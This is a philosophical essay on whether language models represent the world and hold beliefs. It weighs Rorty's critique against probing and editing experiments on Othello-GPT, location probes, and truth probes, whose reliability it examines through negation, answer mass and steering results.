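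The difference is real, but an item with a borrowed function still has a function. Millikan's theory allows a new item to derive its function from the mechanism that produced it, and without some such provision the theory would imply that nobody can think about quarks. Hunger matters to the theory only because it leads selection to favour some detectors over others, and changing a model's weights does that too. Cojocariu's objection is strongest when he combines it with his view that reference requires an individual history of encounters with things, but anyone who holds that view has already rejected the teleological theory for people as well as for models.

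In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant asks what a language model as a whole represents, as philosophers ask of a climate model. He argues that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that the model's makers construct. This makes content explicitly depend on people's purposes, as Rorty would expect, but it leaves open what any single state inside the model is about.

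### Structures that match the world and the text

Iwan Williams reviews several correspondences that researchers have found inside language models. Abdou and colleagues compared three models' arrangements of colour terms with a standard space of perceived colours. The match was modest but statistically significant, with terms for similar colours producing similar activations. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions along which the activations for events were roughly ordered by date, and other directions that corresponded to the locations of places.

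Williams warns that such findings have two rival explanations. The match may be a coincidence, or the internal structure may correspond to something else that resembles the colours or the dates, and this other match may explain what the model does. The obvious alternative is the distribution of words in text. People write about turquoise much as they write about blue, so a model that had learned only this distribution would also place the two words close together.

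The requirement that the system exploit the match is supposed to decide between these explanations, but it is hard to apply to a text-only model. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two castaways and learns to imitate one of them. It can send plausible messages about coconuts without being able to connect the signals with coconuts. Some writers answered that the octopus might build an internal structure that mirrors the castaways' world. Williams replies that this is not enough, because a rat exploits its map to get to food, while the octopus and the model seem to have no task except producing more signals. He still thinks the model could have content about the world, provided that the match with the world explains its success at some task that depends on the world.

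### One direction and four contents

The date directions show how much depends on these choices. The Donation of Constantine is a decree in which the emperor supposedly gave the pope authority over the western empire. Someone forged it, probably in the eighth century, and Lorenzo Valla exposed the forgery in 1440. In a hypothetical case, developers train a language model only on texts from before 1400, when most readers dated the document to the early fourth century, and fine-tune it with raters from the same period. One of the model's directions orders events by date, and the model uses it to say which of two events came first. The activation for the Donation lies next to the one for the Council of Nicaea (325) and well before the one for Muhammad's migration to Medina (622).

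| What fixes the content | What the state is about | Is the state correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, according to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | Which names and dates appear near mentions of the Donation | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, according to the same paper | When people believe the Donation was written | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière | When the Donation was written | No, by about four centuries |
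| A match that the model exploits to put events in order | The Donation's place in the sequence of events | No, since it came after the migration |

The last two contents differ as well. If every activation moved along the direction by the same amount, the dates would all be wrong but the sequence would not change. The structural verdict also holds only if the task is to put events in their true order. If the task is to predict what medieval authors wrote, the model succeeds because the state matches the chronology in their books, and the state is correct. Shea would use the model's history to determine the task, but his theory then faces the same dispute over what that history favoured.

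This disagreement alone does not show that Rorty is right. There were once conflicting theories of what heat was, and one of them was closer to the truth. The first row also describes the model at an earlier stage than the next two, and a state's content may change with the model's training. More importantly, experiments can separate some of the candidates. Developers could fine-tune one copy of the model with raters who go by common opinion and another with raters who examine the Latin of each document, as Valla did. If the second copy then assigned later dates to other forgeries that had deceived everyone, and the first did not, the two copies would be tracking different things, regardless of who interpreted them.

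Rorty's case is better for the original model, whose training never distinguished received opinion from fact. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for neural networks should help predict the effects of interventions, and every row of the table supports the same prediction, that moving the activation later will make the model give a later date. They also want such a theory to explain error, and here the rows differ. An examiner in 1400 can explain the model's good answers by the state's agreement with received opinion. A modern historian will explain its error about the Donation by comparing the state with the document's eighth-century origin. Both explanations are good, and which one someone needs depends on what she wants to know.

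The natural facts exclude nearly everything that the state might have been about, which is much more than Rorty allowed, and training gives researchers ways to exclude more. Where two candidates remain, as they do for the Donation, people choose between them according to their purposes, as the driver does with her gauge. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's contents may be partly alien, because its training differs so much from the history of any animal. The direction might then track some feature of old documents that correlates with their dates but that historians have no name for. In that case all four rows would be wrong, and only further experiments on the model could reveal it.

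## Whether a model's inner game board passes Rorty's test

Rorty's argument that representation explains nothing assumes that the only way to find out whether a representation is accurate is to see whether it succeeds. An experiment could refute this premise. Since 2022, researchers have trained small language models on lists of moves from the board game Othello and tried to read the position of the discs from the models' activations. They know the true position at every point in every game, so they can check their readings against it without looking at the model's next move.

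### The game and the model

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. All the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, and the list of moves does not record these changes.

With letters for rows and numbers for columns, the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Suppose that Black plays C5, which turns D5 black, and White replies with C4, which turns D4 white. Black now has five legal moves, all in column 3:

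| | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | legal | | |
| **C** | legal | White | Black |
| **D** | legal | White | Black |
| **E** | legal | White | Black |
| **F** | legal | | |

D3 is legal, for example, because a disc there would trap the white disc on D4 against the black one on D5.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves. Each move was a single token naming a square, and nothing in the training data described the board or the rules. In new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that the model had not just memorized games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removed about a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

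### Reading the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, only somewhat better than the roughly 27% for linear probes on an untrained network. More flexible, nonlinear probes were wrong about as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with at least 25% on the untrained network. The researchers concluded that the model kept track of the board in a form that a linear probe could not read.

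A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the labels were the problem. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% under the old labels. The new labels make sense in hindsight, because both players follow the same rules, so a network that sorts discs this way can use one procedure on every turn. Nanda and colleagues took this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

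Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later corrected the interpretation of the early scores. He calculated how accurately one could classify the squares by knowing only who placed each disc and ignoring every change of colour. In the position above, this method would misclassify D4 and D5 but get the other four discs right. Over whole games it classifies 80% of squares correctly. The linear black/white probe scored only 74% in his analysis, so its score is no evidence that the model had computed which discs changed colour. With the mine/theirs labels, the same method scores 81% and the linear probe 99%, which Garg estimates is 92% of the way from the baseline to a perfect score.

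### Editing the board

None of this shows that the model uses the board. To find out, Li and colleagues altered the activations until their probe reported a different colour on one square, and then checked whether the model's predictions fitted the altered board. Suppose they changed D4 from white to black in the position above. Black's legal moves would then be:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
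| **B** | legal | legal | |
| **C** | legal | White | Black |
| **D** | | Black | Black |
| **E** | legal | White | Black |
| **F** | legal | legal | |

B4 and F4 have become legal, because each would trap a white disc against D4, and D3 has become illegal. The researchers took as many of the model's top predictions as there are legal moves on the altered board, here six, and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. A model unaffected by the edit would predict the original five moves and one other, making four errors, or two if the sixth prediction were B4 or F4.

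Over 1,000 test cases, predictions made after the edit averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without it. In another 1,000 cases, the edit produced a board that no legal game could reach, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Nanda and colleagues did equally well with a simpler method, adding the "mine" or "theirs" direction for the square to the activations at each layer.

The unreachable boards are the strongest part of this evidence, because the model cannot have memorized which moves go with them. Beckmann and Queloz compare the original discovery to finding that a creature calling out legal moves has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that shows the state of the game. The edits are like swapping a seed and hearing the calls change to match. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), research on the model supports a two-step account, in which it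 first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

The accuracy of the inner board explains much of the model's success, but this account is incomplete for the second half of the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the model often had the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probes first read the whole board correctly. The probes also became less accurate near the end of the game. Edits to late positions still changed the predictions as expected, so the model probably uses both the board and some simpler method, such as detecting empty squares surrounded by discs.

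### Learning the moves without the board

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether models that predict legal moves well have learned to process games in terms of boards at all. Many different lists of moves lead to the same board, and a model that has learned this should easily learn a new task whose answer depends only on the board. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a model further on 100 labelled examples, and examined its predictions for other lists of moves. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels.

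A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for giving the same answer when two lists of moves led to the same board, and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not helped with the first task and had made performance on the second worse. The models tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained models to output the board, the boards were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the correct ones.

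The position after C5 and C4 shows how this can happen. If a model treated C5 as empty, it would still get all five of Black's legal moves right. The mistake would matter only later. If Black plays B3, White can reply at B6 only because there is a black disc on C5 to trap.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Linear probes can read nearly every square from Othello-GPT, including squares that make no difference to the next move, and edits show that the model uses this information. Vafa and colleagues tested what other models rely on when they learn something new from very few examples, and a model might have the board available without relying on it then. But their results do count against the claim that any model that predicts legal moves must have learned the board.

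The training data also matter. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) describe a study by Vafa and others of a version of Othello-GPT trained on human championship games. Unlike the version trained on random games, it would predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. Li and colleagues had about 140,000 championship games and 20 million random ones, and their best probes made several times as many errors on the model trained on championship games as on the one trained on random games.

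### One wrong square

Suppose that nobody has edited anything, and the model predicts the illegal move B4 after C5 and C4. Before seeing the prediction, a researcher had used a probe to read the board from an earlier layer. The probe was right on every square except D4, which it labelled "mine" instead of "theirs". A plausible explanation is that the model treated D4 as if White had not just turned it over. When the turn passes to Black, the discs already on the board switch between "mine" and "theirs", except for those that White has just turned over. From this one error, the researcher could have predicted that the model would favour B4 and F4 and avoid D3.

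The case is invented, since Othello-GPT hardly ever errs so early in the game. Cao and colleagues measured the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games, and found that it rises to 7.1% by move 58. The probes also become less accurate near the end of the game, which fits the idea that the model makes illegal moves because its inner board has squares wrong, but both changes might result from late positions being harder. Cao and colleagues classify illegal moves by the rule they break: the square is occupied, the move traps nothing (as with B4), or it is the other player's turn. To test whether wrong squares cause illegal moves, researchers could collect the model's illegal moves, check whether the inner board had an error that would have made each one legal, and see whether correcting that square restored legal play.

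Does "it misrepresented D4" explain anything that the causal story leaves out? The causal story might be that the activation had a certain value along a certain direction, later layers multiplied it by certain weights, and this raised the probability of B4. If it is complete, that story explains why the model predicted B4, but not why the prediction was illegal, or why exactly the same processing would have led to a legal move in a game where D4 really was black. Explaining that requires mentioning the disc on D4.

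A follower of Rorty can mention the disc without using the word "represent". D4 was white, but the model was in a state that normally goes with a black disc there when it is Black's turn. The state had its usual effects, so the model made a move that would have been legal if D4 had been black. This explanation is as good as saying that the model misrepresented D4, and it is probably what a researcher would mean by that. But it refers to the board as well as to numbers and weights. It groups a huge variety of activations by the disc that normally goes with them, and without that grouping nobody could derive three predictions about moves from one reading of D4. "Misrepresented" therefore adds something only to a causal story that leaves out the board.

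Some researchers would accept this as an account of representation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. An activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information, and if the activation can misrepresent the property. They test the third condition by inserting an activation from another input and seeing whether the model becomes more likely to mistake the present input for one that has the property. The board states meet all three conditions. But calling the model's response in that test a mistake assumes an existing standard for what the activation should register. In Othello, that standard comes from the rules of the game rather than from the test.

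### The no-miracles argument

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want to show that the states of successful networks correspond to things in the world. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science. Hilary Putnam argued that science could succeed as it does only by a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Applied to networks, the argument runs as follows:

1. Well-trained networks make accurate predictions about new cases in many fields.
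2. If their states and computations did not at least roughly correspond to the things and laws that produced the data, this accuracy would be a miracle.
3. We should prefer an explanation that does not involve a miracle.
4. So their states and computations probably do correspond, at least roughly, to those things and laws.

They also apply the argument to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and the activations behave like representations when researchers intervene on them, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation did not match how the network works.

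Rorty could answer as he answered Bernard Williams. Until someone has found the correspondence in some other way, "it predicts well because it corresponds to the world" explains no more than "opium causes sleep because it has dormitive power." He could add Bas van Fraassen's point that we should not be surprised that our current scientific theories succeed, because we have thrown out those that failed. Training likewise changes weights that predict badly.

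Van Fraassen's point explains why we end up with models that succeed, but not how one of them makes legal moves after an opening that wasn't in its training data. Othello-GPT does this by computing where the discs are and using that to choose a move. Researchers know this from probes and edits, so they don't need to infer it from the model's success. They need the no-miracles argument only for models they haven't examined in this way, where it looks unreliable.

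Vafa and colleagues supply the best counterexample. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. For five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's law. Three of the five left out the distance between the planet and its sun. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model they had given the true masses, positions and velocities.

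The transformer's states may still correspond to something real, such as the shapes of the orbits, which Kepler described correctly without knowing the law of gravity. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because it shows only how the model extends what it has learned to a new task. But the second premise covers laws as well as things, and this model predicted new orbits very accurately without behaving as though it had learned the law that produced them. If the argument shows only that something in a network corresponds to something in the world, researchers cannot use it to tell whether the feature they have labelled "force" is about force.

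### A correspondence in our vocabulary

Someone who sympathizes with Rorty can also doubt the board. Nothing in Othello-GPT looks like a board, and researchers have to say what its states should match. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes this explicit with what it calls bridge principles, which people supply. These include the convention that assigns each token to a square and the rule that turns a list of moves into a position. On this Rortian view, all that happens in the network is that some states vary with what we call the position and affect what we call the moves.

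People supply the vocabulary for describing a model's internal states, but they do not control how well it fits. Li and colleagues tried to read black and white with a linear probe but could not. Still, the evidence does not single out one vocabulary, since a nonlinear probe can read black and white very accurately, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between those labels and "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues make a similar point with an imaginary neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Researchers could call this a distorted representation of distance or a straightforward representation of the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation.

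The more serious problem is that in Othello the position follows from the list of moves. A state that varies with the position also varies with a complicated property of the list, so the experiments cannot show which of the two it is about. A program generated the random games, so they had no physical board. Suppose that in a game on a physical board a player forgets to turn over the disc on D4, nobody notices, and the players happen to make only moves that are legal either way. A model given the transcript would have D4 as white, while the disc on the table would be black. One could say that the model was right about the position under the rules or wrong about the table. Training on transcripts gives no reason to expect it to register the table.

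So the experiments support the claim that the model's states can be correct or incorrect about the position, as the rules of Othello define it. An Othello position is less than many people mean by "the world". The claim also fits Brandom's account of authority, in which people can make a thing the standard for what they say. People invented the rules, but having done so, they no longer decide what colour the disc on D4 is after the moves C5 and C4.

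### The premise that fails

The Othello experiments undermine the third premise of Rorty's argument, that there is no way to tell whether a representation is accurate apart from its success. Researchers can compare the inner board with the real position square by square before the model has made a move, just as a chemist can find morphine in a sample without giving it to anyone. The experiments also show that accuracy is distinct from success. Late in the game, the model often has the right moves before it has the right board, and after researchers edit the inner board, the model's moves fit that board but break the rules. Neither could happen if "accurate" were only another name for "successful".

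Rorty could count a high probe score as one more success but, as with Perrin's results, that would make the premise true by stipulation. The narrow reading of his argument is a better defence. It survives because it already allows researchers to compare a model's state with their own description of the position. He can also still say that accuracy adds nothing once we have described the disc on D4 and the model's state. But he can no longer say that explaining the success of inner states by their accuracy is always like explaining the effects of opium by its dormitive power.

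### Where there is no agreed board

The test also works in other domains, such as geography, where people agree on the facts and can look them up. Garg re-examined a study that read the locations of places from the activations of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Short sequences of letters in the places' names alone predicted their coordinates around the world with an *R*² of 0.61, since names look different in different countries. The probes still closed between 63% and 77% of the gap between that score and a perfect one, which is good evidence that the model has information about where places are. For places within New York City, the letters scored 0.33 and the probes scored 0.22 or 0.36, depending on the size of the model. The names alone do about as well as the better probe, so its score is not good evidence that the model has even a rough map of the city. Even when people agree on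 the map, comparing a probe's predictions with it means little without a baseline, and the comparison doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

Many of the things people want to find in a language model have no agreed correct labels. Suppose researchers look for a direction that tracks whether a driver in a story was negligent. They need labelled examples, but lawyers disagree about negligence. If the probe fails, the model may lack the information, or the labels may be bad. Nanda and colleagues could attribute the failure to the labels because they knew where every disc was and only had to describe it differently. With negligence, changing the labels may mean changing one's opinion about which drivers were at fault.

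Researchers might then look for agreement among models. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) suggests that if networks discover real patterns, networks with different designs should arrive at similar representations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found some evidence of this in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on the game, and the models learned very similar features of the board. But models trained on the same data may also share its errors. In Othello, researchers can check for such errors by comparing the shared features with the actual position. For negligence, they would have only the models' agreement, and Rorty thought that justification was never more than agreement within a community.

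## Whether a truth probe finds what a model believes

Researchers can read the board from Othello-GPT without saying that the model believes anything. They use truth probes to make stronger claims. They train these probes on activations from statements they have labelled "true", such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", or "false", such as "Russia is smaller than Hungary" (Friedman and Duede 2026, *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*). If a probe then sorts unfamiliar statements correctly, researchers may conclude that the model believes the ones the probe marks "true". Some hope to use such probes as lie detectors. Both uses assume that a probe can find what a model believes, which a follower of Davidson would deny before seeing any results.

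### The argument from holism

Holism is the view that a belief is what it is only through its links with many others. Someone may repeat "The ferry is in dock" every morning, but if she does not also think that a ferry is a boat, that it carries passengers and that it can leave, it is doubtful that she has any belief about a ferry. Davidson held this view, and it leads to an argument against truth probes:

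1. A belief is the belief it is because of its links with many other beliefs.
2. A feature is the feature it is because of its geometry, meaning its direction in activation space. This would be the same if the rest of the network were different.
3. So no single feature is a belief.

Robert Brandom calls the resulting picture content without a vehicle. A person's belief has a content, such as that the ferry is in dock, but no inner item carries that content. Brandom traces the idea through Davidson and the American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker. Davidson compared ascribing beliefs to weighing. We use numbers to keep track of how heavy things are, but a sack of grain does not contain a number, or a weight as a separate object. Similarly, we can use sentences to keep track of people's states of mind without supposing that a person contains an object for each sentence. In *Explaining Attitudes*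 (1995), Baker argued against the view that beliefs are brain states, which she called the Standard View. She thought that whether a man believes that the ferry is in depends on what he does, says and thinks, and would do, say and think in other circumstances. In her view, he needs a brain for all of this, but no part of the brain has to correspond to the belief.

The conclusion does not follow from the two premises, because we can often identify the same thing in two ways. A raised hand counts as a vote because of its role in a council meeting, even though we can spot it by its position. Similarly, an activation could be the vehicle of a belief because of its role in the whole system, even though researchers find it by its geometry.

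A defender of the argument can block this reply only by adding the premise that no single state ever plays the role of a particular belief. This premise concerns how a brain or a network works, and holism about belief does not establish it. Davidson thought that every mental event, such as noticing that the ferry has arrived, is also a physical event, so he had no reason to deny that such events happen somewhere in particular.

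A truth direction cannot be the belief that the ferry is in dock, because the same direction is used for statements about capitals and chemical elements. At most, it marks the attitude of taking something to be true, and the activation for a particular statement supplies the content. That activation exists only while the model processes the statement, whereas people go on believing that Paris is in France while they are asleep. If a model has lasting beliefs of that kind, they depend on its weights, which a probe does not read. A truth probe could therefore detect only something like a judgement, the model's response to the statement it is processing.

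### Truth probes and negated statements

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues trained a truth probe without any labels. They gave a model each statement together with its negation. If *p* is the probe's score for the statement and *q* its score for the negation, training minimizes

(*p* − (1 − *q*))² + min(*p*, *q*)².

The first term is smallest when the two scores add up to 1, and the second penalizes a probe for giving everything 0.5. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 produce a total of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two scores of 0.5 produce 0.25. The method relies on the link between a belief and the rejection of its opposite, which is one of the links that matter to holists. But many properties besides truth, such as being what most people would say, belong to only one of a statement and its negation. A probe that gave every true statement 0 and every false one 1 would also produce the lowest possible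 total.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained their 2023 classifiers on affirmative statements labeled true or false. When Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested this approach on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Japan," it failed, which shows that such classifiers do not detect truth in general.

Later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests why. As Friedman and Duede recount, it describes two directions related to truth. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The other also depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. In an invented model with one coordinate for each direction, suppose that training on affirmative statements produced a probe with weights (0.5, 1):

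| Statement | Activation | Score before the sigmoid | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 1) | 1.5 | True |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −1) | −1.5 | False |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −1) | −0.5 | False |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 1) | 0.5 | True |

The two coordinates always match on affirmative statements, so nothing in the training data favored the first over the second. The probe gets every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong. Training on both kinds would fix this by shifting the weight to the first coordinate.

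Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark gave the best-known evidence for a general truth direction. They argued in 2024 that in sufficiently large models true and false statements separate along a line, and that a probe trained on one set of statements works on others. They also changed a model's activations so that it treated a false statement as true, or a true one as false.

### Four criteria for belief

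Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024 that an inner state must meet four conditions to count as a belief:

- **Accuracy.** States of this kind are mostly true where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** They fit together. For example, the system does not represent both a statement and its negation as true.
- **Uniformity.** They work the same way across different subjects.
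- **Use.** They typically help to produce what the system does.

The first two criteria closely resemble the two halves of Davidson's principle of charity. The criteria are also holistic, since nobody can tell from one activation whether a system's states are mostly true, whether they cohere or whether they extend across subjects. Researchers who apply the criteria use geometry to find a candidate, but they decide whether it is a belief by looking at its relations to other states and to the model's output. This turns the reply about roles into a test, and premise 2 describes only the first step of their work.

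Rorty could accept most of this. He would object to Friedman and Duede's reason for the accuracy condition, which is that we explain success by the truth of beliefs. But the condition can be justified without that reason, because an interpreter has to rely on charity whatever explains the system's success.

Accuracy is hard to test because other properties usually accompany truth. Friedman and Duede mention whether a statement is reasonable, common knowledge or widely believed by experts. A probe for any of these would give "China is bigger than the Vatican" a high score. A probe might also be tracking how likely the model is to give a particular answer, which depends on the model rather than on people's opinions.

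### Probes that follow the model's own answers

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that this likelihood organizes the directions that researchers have associated with correctness, safety and social bias. A model can give the same answer in many different words. The answer mass of an answer is the total probability of all the continuations that give it. Suppose that someone asks which is farther north, Rome or New York, and that a model has only five possible continuations:

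| Continuation | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Rome" | 0.30 | Rome |
| "Rome, by about a degree" | 0.10 | Rome |
| "New York" | 0.25 | New York |
| "New York is farther north" | 0.20 | New York |
| "It's New York" | 0.15 | New York |

Rome, the correct answer, has an answer mass of 0.40, and New York has 0.60. New York is therefore the more probable answer, even though "Rome" is the most probable single continuation. Yu and colleagues compare two answers by the logarithm of the ratio of their masses. Here it is ln(0.40/0.60) ≈ −0.41, and the negative sign means that correctness and answer mass conflict. If the correct answer were Oslo, with a mass of 0.95, and the alternative were Madrid, with 0.05, the logarithm would be ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94, and correctness and answer mass would be aligned.

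According to the hypothesis, the more mass an answer has, the farther its activation lies along a direction that is the same for every question. Models usually give correct answers more mass than wrong ones, so a probe trained on correct and wrong answers could learn to detect answer mass and appear to have found correctness. The hypothesis also predicts that, before the model answers, another direction shows how concentrated the masses are. Yu and colleagues measure concentration by the probability that two independent answers agree, which is 0.40² + 0.60² = 0.52 for the question about Rome and 0.905 for the one about Oslo. Linear probes at the last token of the question correctly order pairs of new questions by concentration 63% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

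To separate correctness from answer mass, Yu and colleagues trained pairs of probes on four models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, using multiple-choice questions about science, social bias and safety. The training data always labelled the correct answer "correct", but that answer had far more mass than the wrong one in the first probe's data and far less in the second's. The researchers then used both probes to choose answers to the same new questions and compared the results with a simple baseline, which chooses the answer whose words have the highest average probability under the model. The first probe beat the baseline in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, and the second fell below it in all twelve. The researchers call this a reversal, although a probe can fall below this baseline and still do better than guessing.

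They also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the positive example, so the training included no correct answers. On the science questions, these probes still chose the correct answer 70% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 65% for the baseline and 25% for guessing. The baseline is not very demanding, since it scores each answer without showing the model the alternatives. Even so, the result shows that a high score on new questions is weak evidence that a probe has found the model's representation of correctness.

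The reversal was clearer with steering. For Gemma-3-4B, the researchers averaged the differences between activations for correct and wrong answers, then added the resulting vector to the model's activations as it answered questions about bias and safety. The vector raised the probability of the correct answer more than that of the wrong answer when the correct answer was already more probable, but it favoured the wrong answer when that was more probable. In the example above, a vector meant to promote correct answers would push the model further towards New York. The researchers ran this test on only one model and two datasets, so the steering result is less well supported than the results for probes.

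The pattern is also weaker for mathematical word problems that a model answers in its own words. Aligned training still did better than conflicting training in all four models, but in one of them both probes beat the baseline. In a further test with a smaller Qwen model that writes out its reasoning, the probes were used to choose among 128 sampled answers to each of 188 questions. The probe trained on aligned pairs was right 79% of the time, and the one trained on conflicting pairs was right 71% of the time, a modest drop. If the second probe had learned only to prefer improbable answers, it would have chosen a wrong answer whenever one was rarer than the correct one. It may therefore have detected something besides answer mass, though on some questions all 128 answers may have been correct.

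If the hypothesis is right about the multiple-choice tasks, these probes do not detect truth, but they might still detect belief. If someone mistakenly believes that New York is farther north than Rome, an instrument for reading her beliefs should detect that false belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition allows for this, because it requires truth only where we would expect the system to get things right. A probe that tracked the facts even when the model was wrong would be a worse guide to what the model believes.

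Answer mass is still not the same as belief. A model may favour "New York" because people usually write that, or because it has been prompted to play someone who is bad at geography, and its answer mass would be the same in either case. Researchers can also estimate answer mass without looking inside the model, by sampling its answers many times. A probe that measures only answer mass saves them some computation, but they could learn the same thing from the model's behaviour.

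### Reading a state and changing it

The conditions of accuracy and use can favour different directions in the same model. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a range of directions in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. One end is the mean difference, which runs from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. Towards the other end, directions take more account of how widely activations vary within each group.

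Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations, and the mean activations for true and false answers differ by (2, 1). Within each group, the activations have a variance of 4 along the first dimension and 0.25 along the second, and the two vary independently. Dividing each part of the difference by its variance gives the direction that best separates the groups, (0.5, 4). The first dimension contains most of the difference between true and false answers, but it is so noisy that the best probe gives it little weight. A researcher who steered along the probe's direction would therefore hardly change the activations along the first dimension, where the groups differ most.

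Sadeghi and Becker found a similar split in real models. A larger push usually has a larger effect, so they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the direction that worked best as a probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. But the mean difference was a much worse probe. Across truthfulness and sentiment, it scored a random positive example above a random negative one 60% to 89% of the time, compared with 96% to 98% for the best probe. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, so the steering gap depends on the concept.

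It would be a mistake to ask which of the two is the model's real truth direction. A probe's weights specify how to extract information from noisy activations, and they may be large for a dimension that has little influence on the output. The results show that finding a good probe is not enough to find the part of the activation that affects the answer, though the model may still use the information that the probe extracts. If the activation is the vehicle of a belief, the probe's direction does not identify that vehicle.

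### Decoded beliefs and choices

A belief should also combine with other states to produce sensible choices. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* tests this with a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a user and then learns which one the user preferred. To do well, it has to work out how much the user cares about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Bayes' rule specifies what the model should conclude from each choice, so the researchers could compare the beliefs they decoded with the ideal ones.

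They trained one copy of a model on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another on the users' actual choices. Linear probes could read estimates of the users' preferences from both models, more accurately from the first. But how far these decoded beliefs were from the ideal did not predict how far the model's choice probabilities were (*p* > 0.5). A probe for the choice probabilities themselves did predict this.

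The researchers warn that this is not evidence that the beliefs don't matter. The models mostly failed when the ideal assistant had no clear favourite among the flights. In such cases, a model could be undecided because it had the wrong idea of the user, or because it had the right idea and the flights were about equally good, and a statistical comparison cannot show which.

They therefore changed the beliefs by mixing in average activations from cases with a strong preference, such as for low prices, and checked whether the model's recommendation changed exactly when the ideal assistant's would. The copy trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations scored 0.77, while the other scored 0.52, close to chance. The second copy still contained useful information, since explicitly calculating the best flight from its decoded beliefs gave an accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the model's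 own recommendations. So probes found belief-like states in both copies, but only the first copy clearly acted on them.

Even in that copy, changing a single token at a single layer had no effect. The researchers had to alter eight layers and more than thirty tokens to change the recommendations. If the model has a belief about the user, its vehicle is spread widely through the network. This counts against the idea that each belief has its own feature, but it doesn't support the idea that a belief can have content without a vehicle, since the researchers did find a set of activations that changed the recommendations in the right way.

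### Believing and accepting

A state could meet all four criteria and still not be a belief. A walker who thinks the ice on a lake is probably thick enough may still plan her route as if it were thin, because being wrong would be so dangerous. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this acceptance, which means treating something as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. Friedman and Duede argue that probes cannot show whether a model believes a statement or merely accepts it. Like beliefs, acceptances guide action, occur in every domain and have to fit together to some extent.

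Philosophers distinguish belief, which responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, from acceptance, which shifts with what is at stake. If the walker would cross the same ice to rescue a child, without having learned anything new about it, she had only accepted that it was thin. Friedman and Duede think that a classifier trained on the labels "true" and "false" is much too coarse to detect this difference, and that designing suitable data would be a research project in itself.

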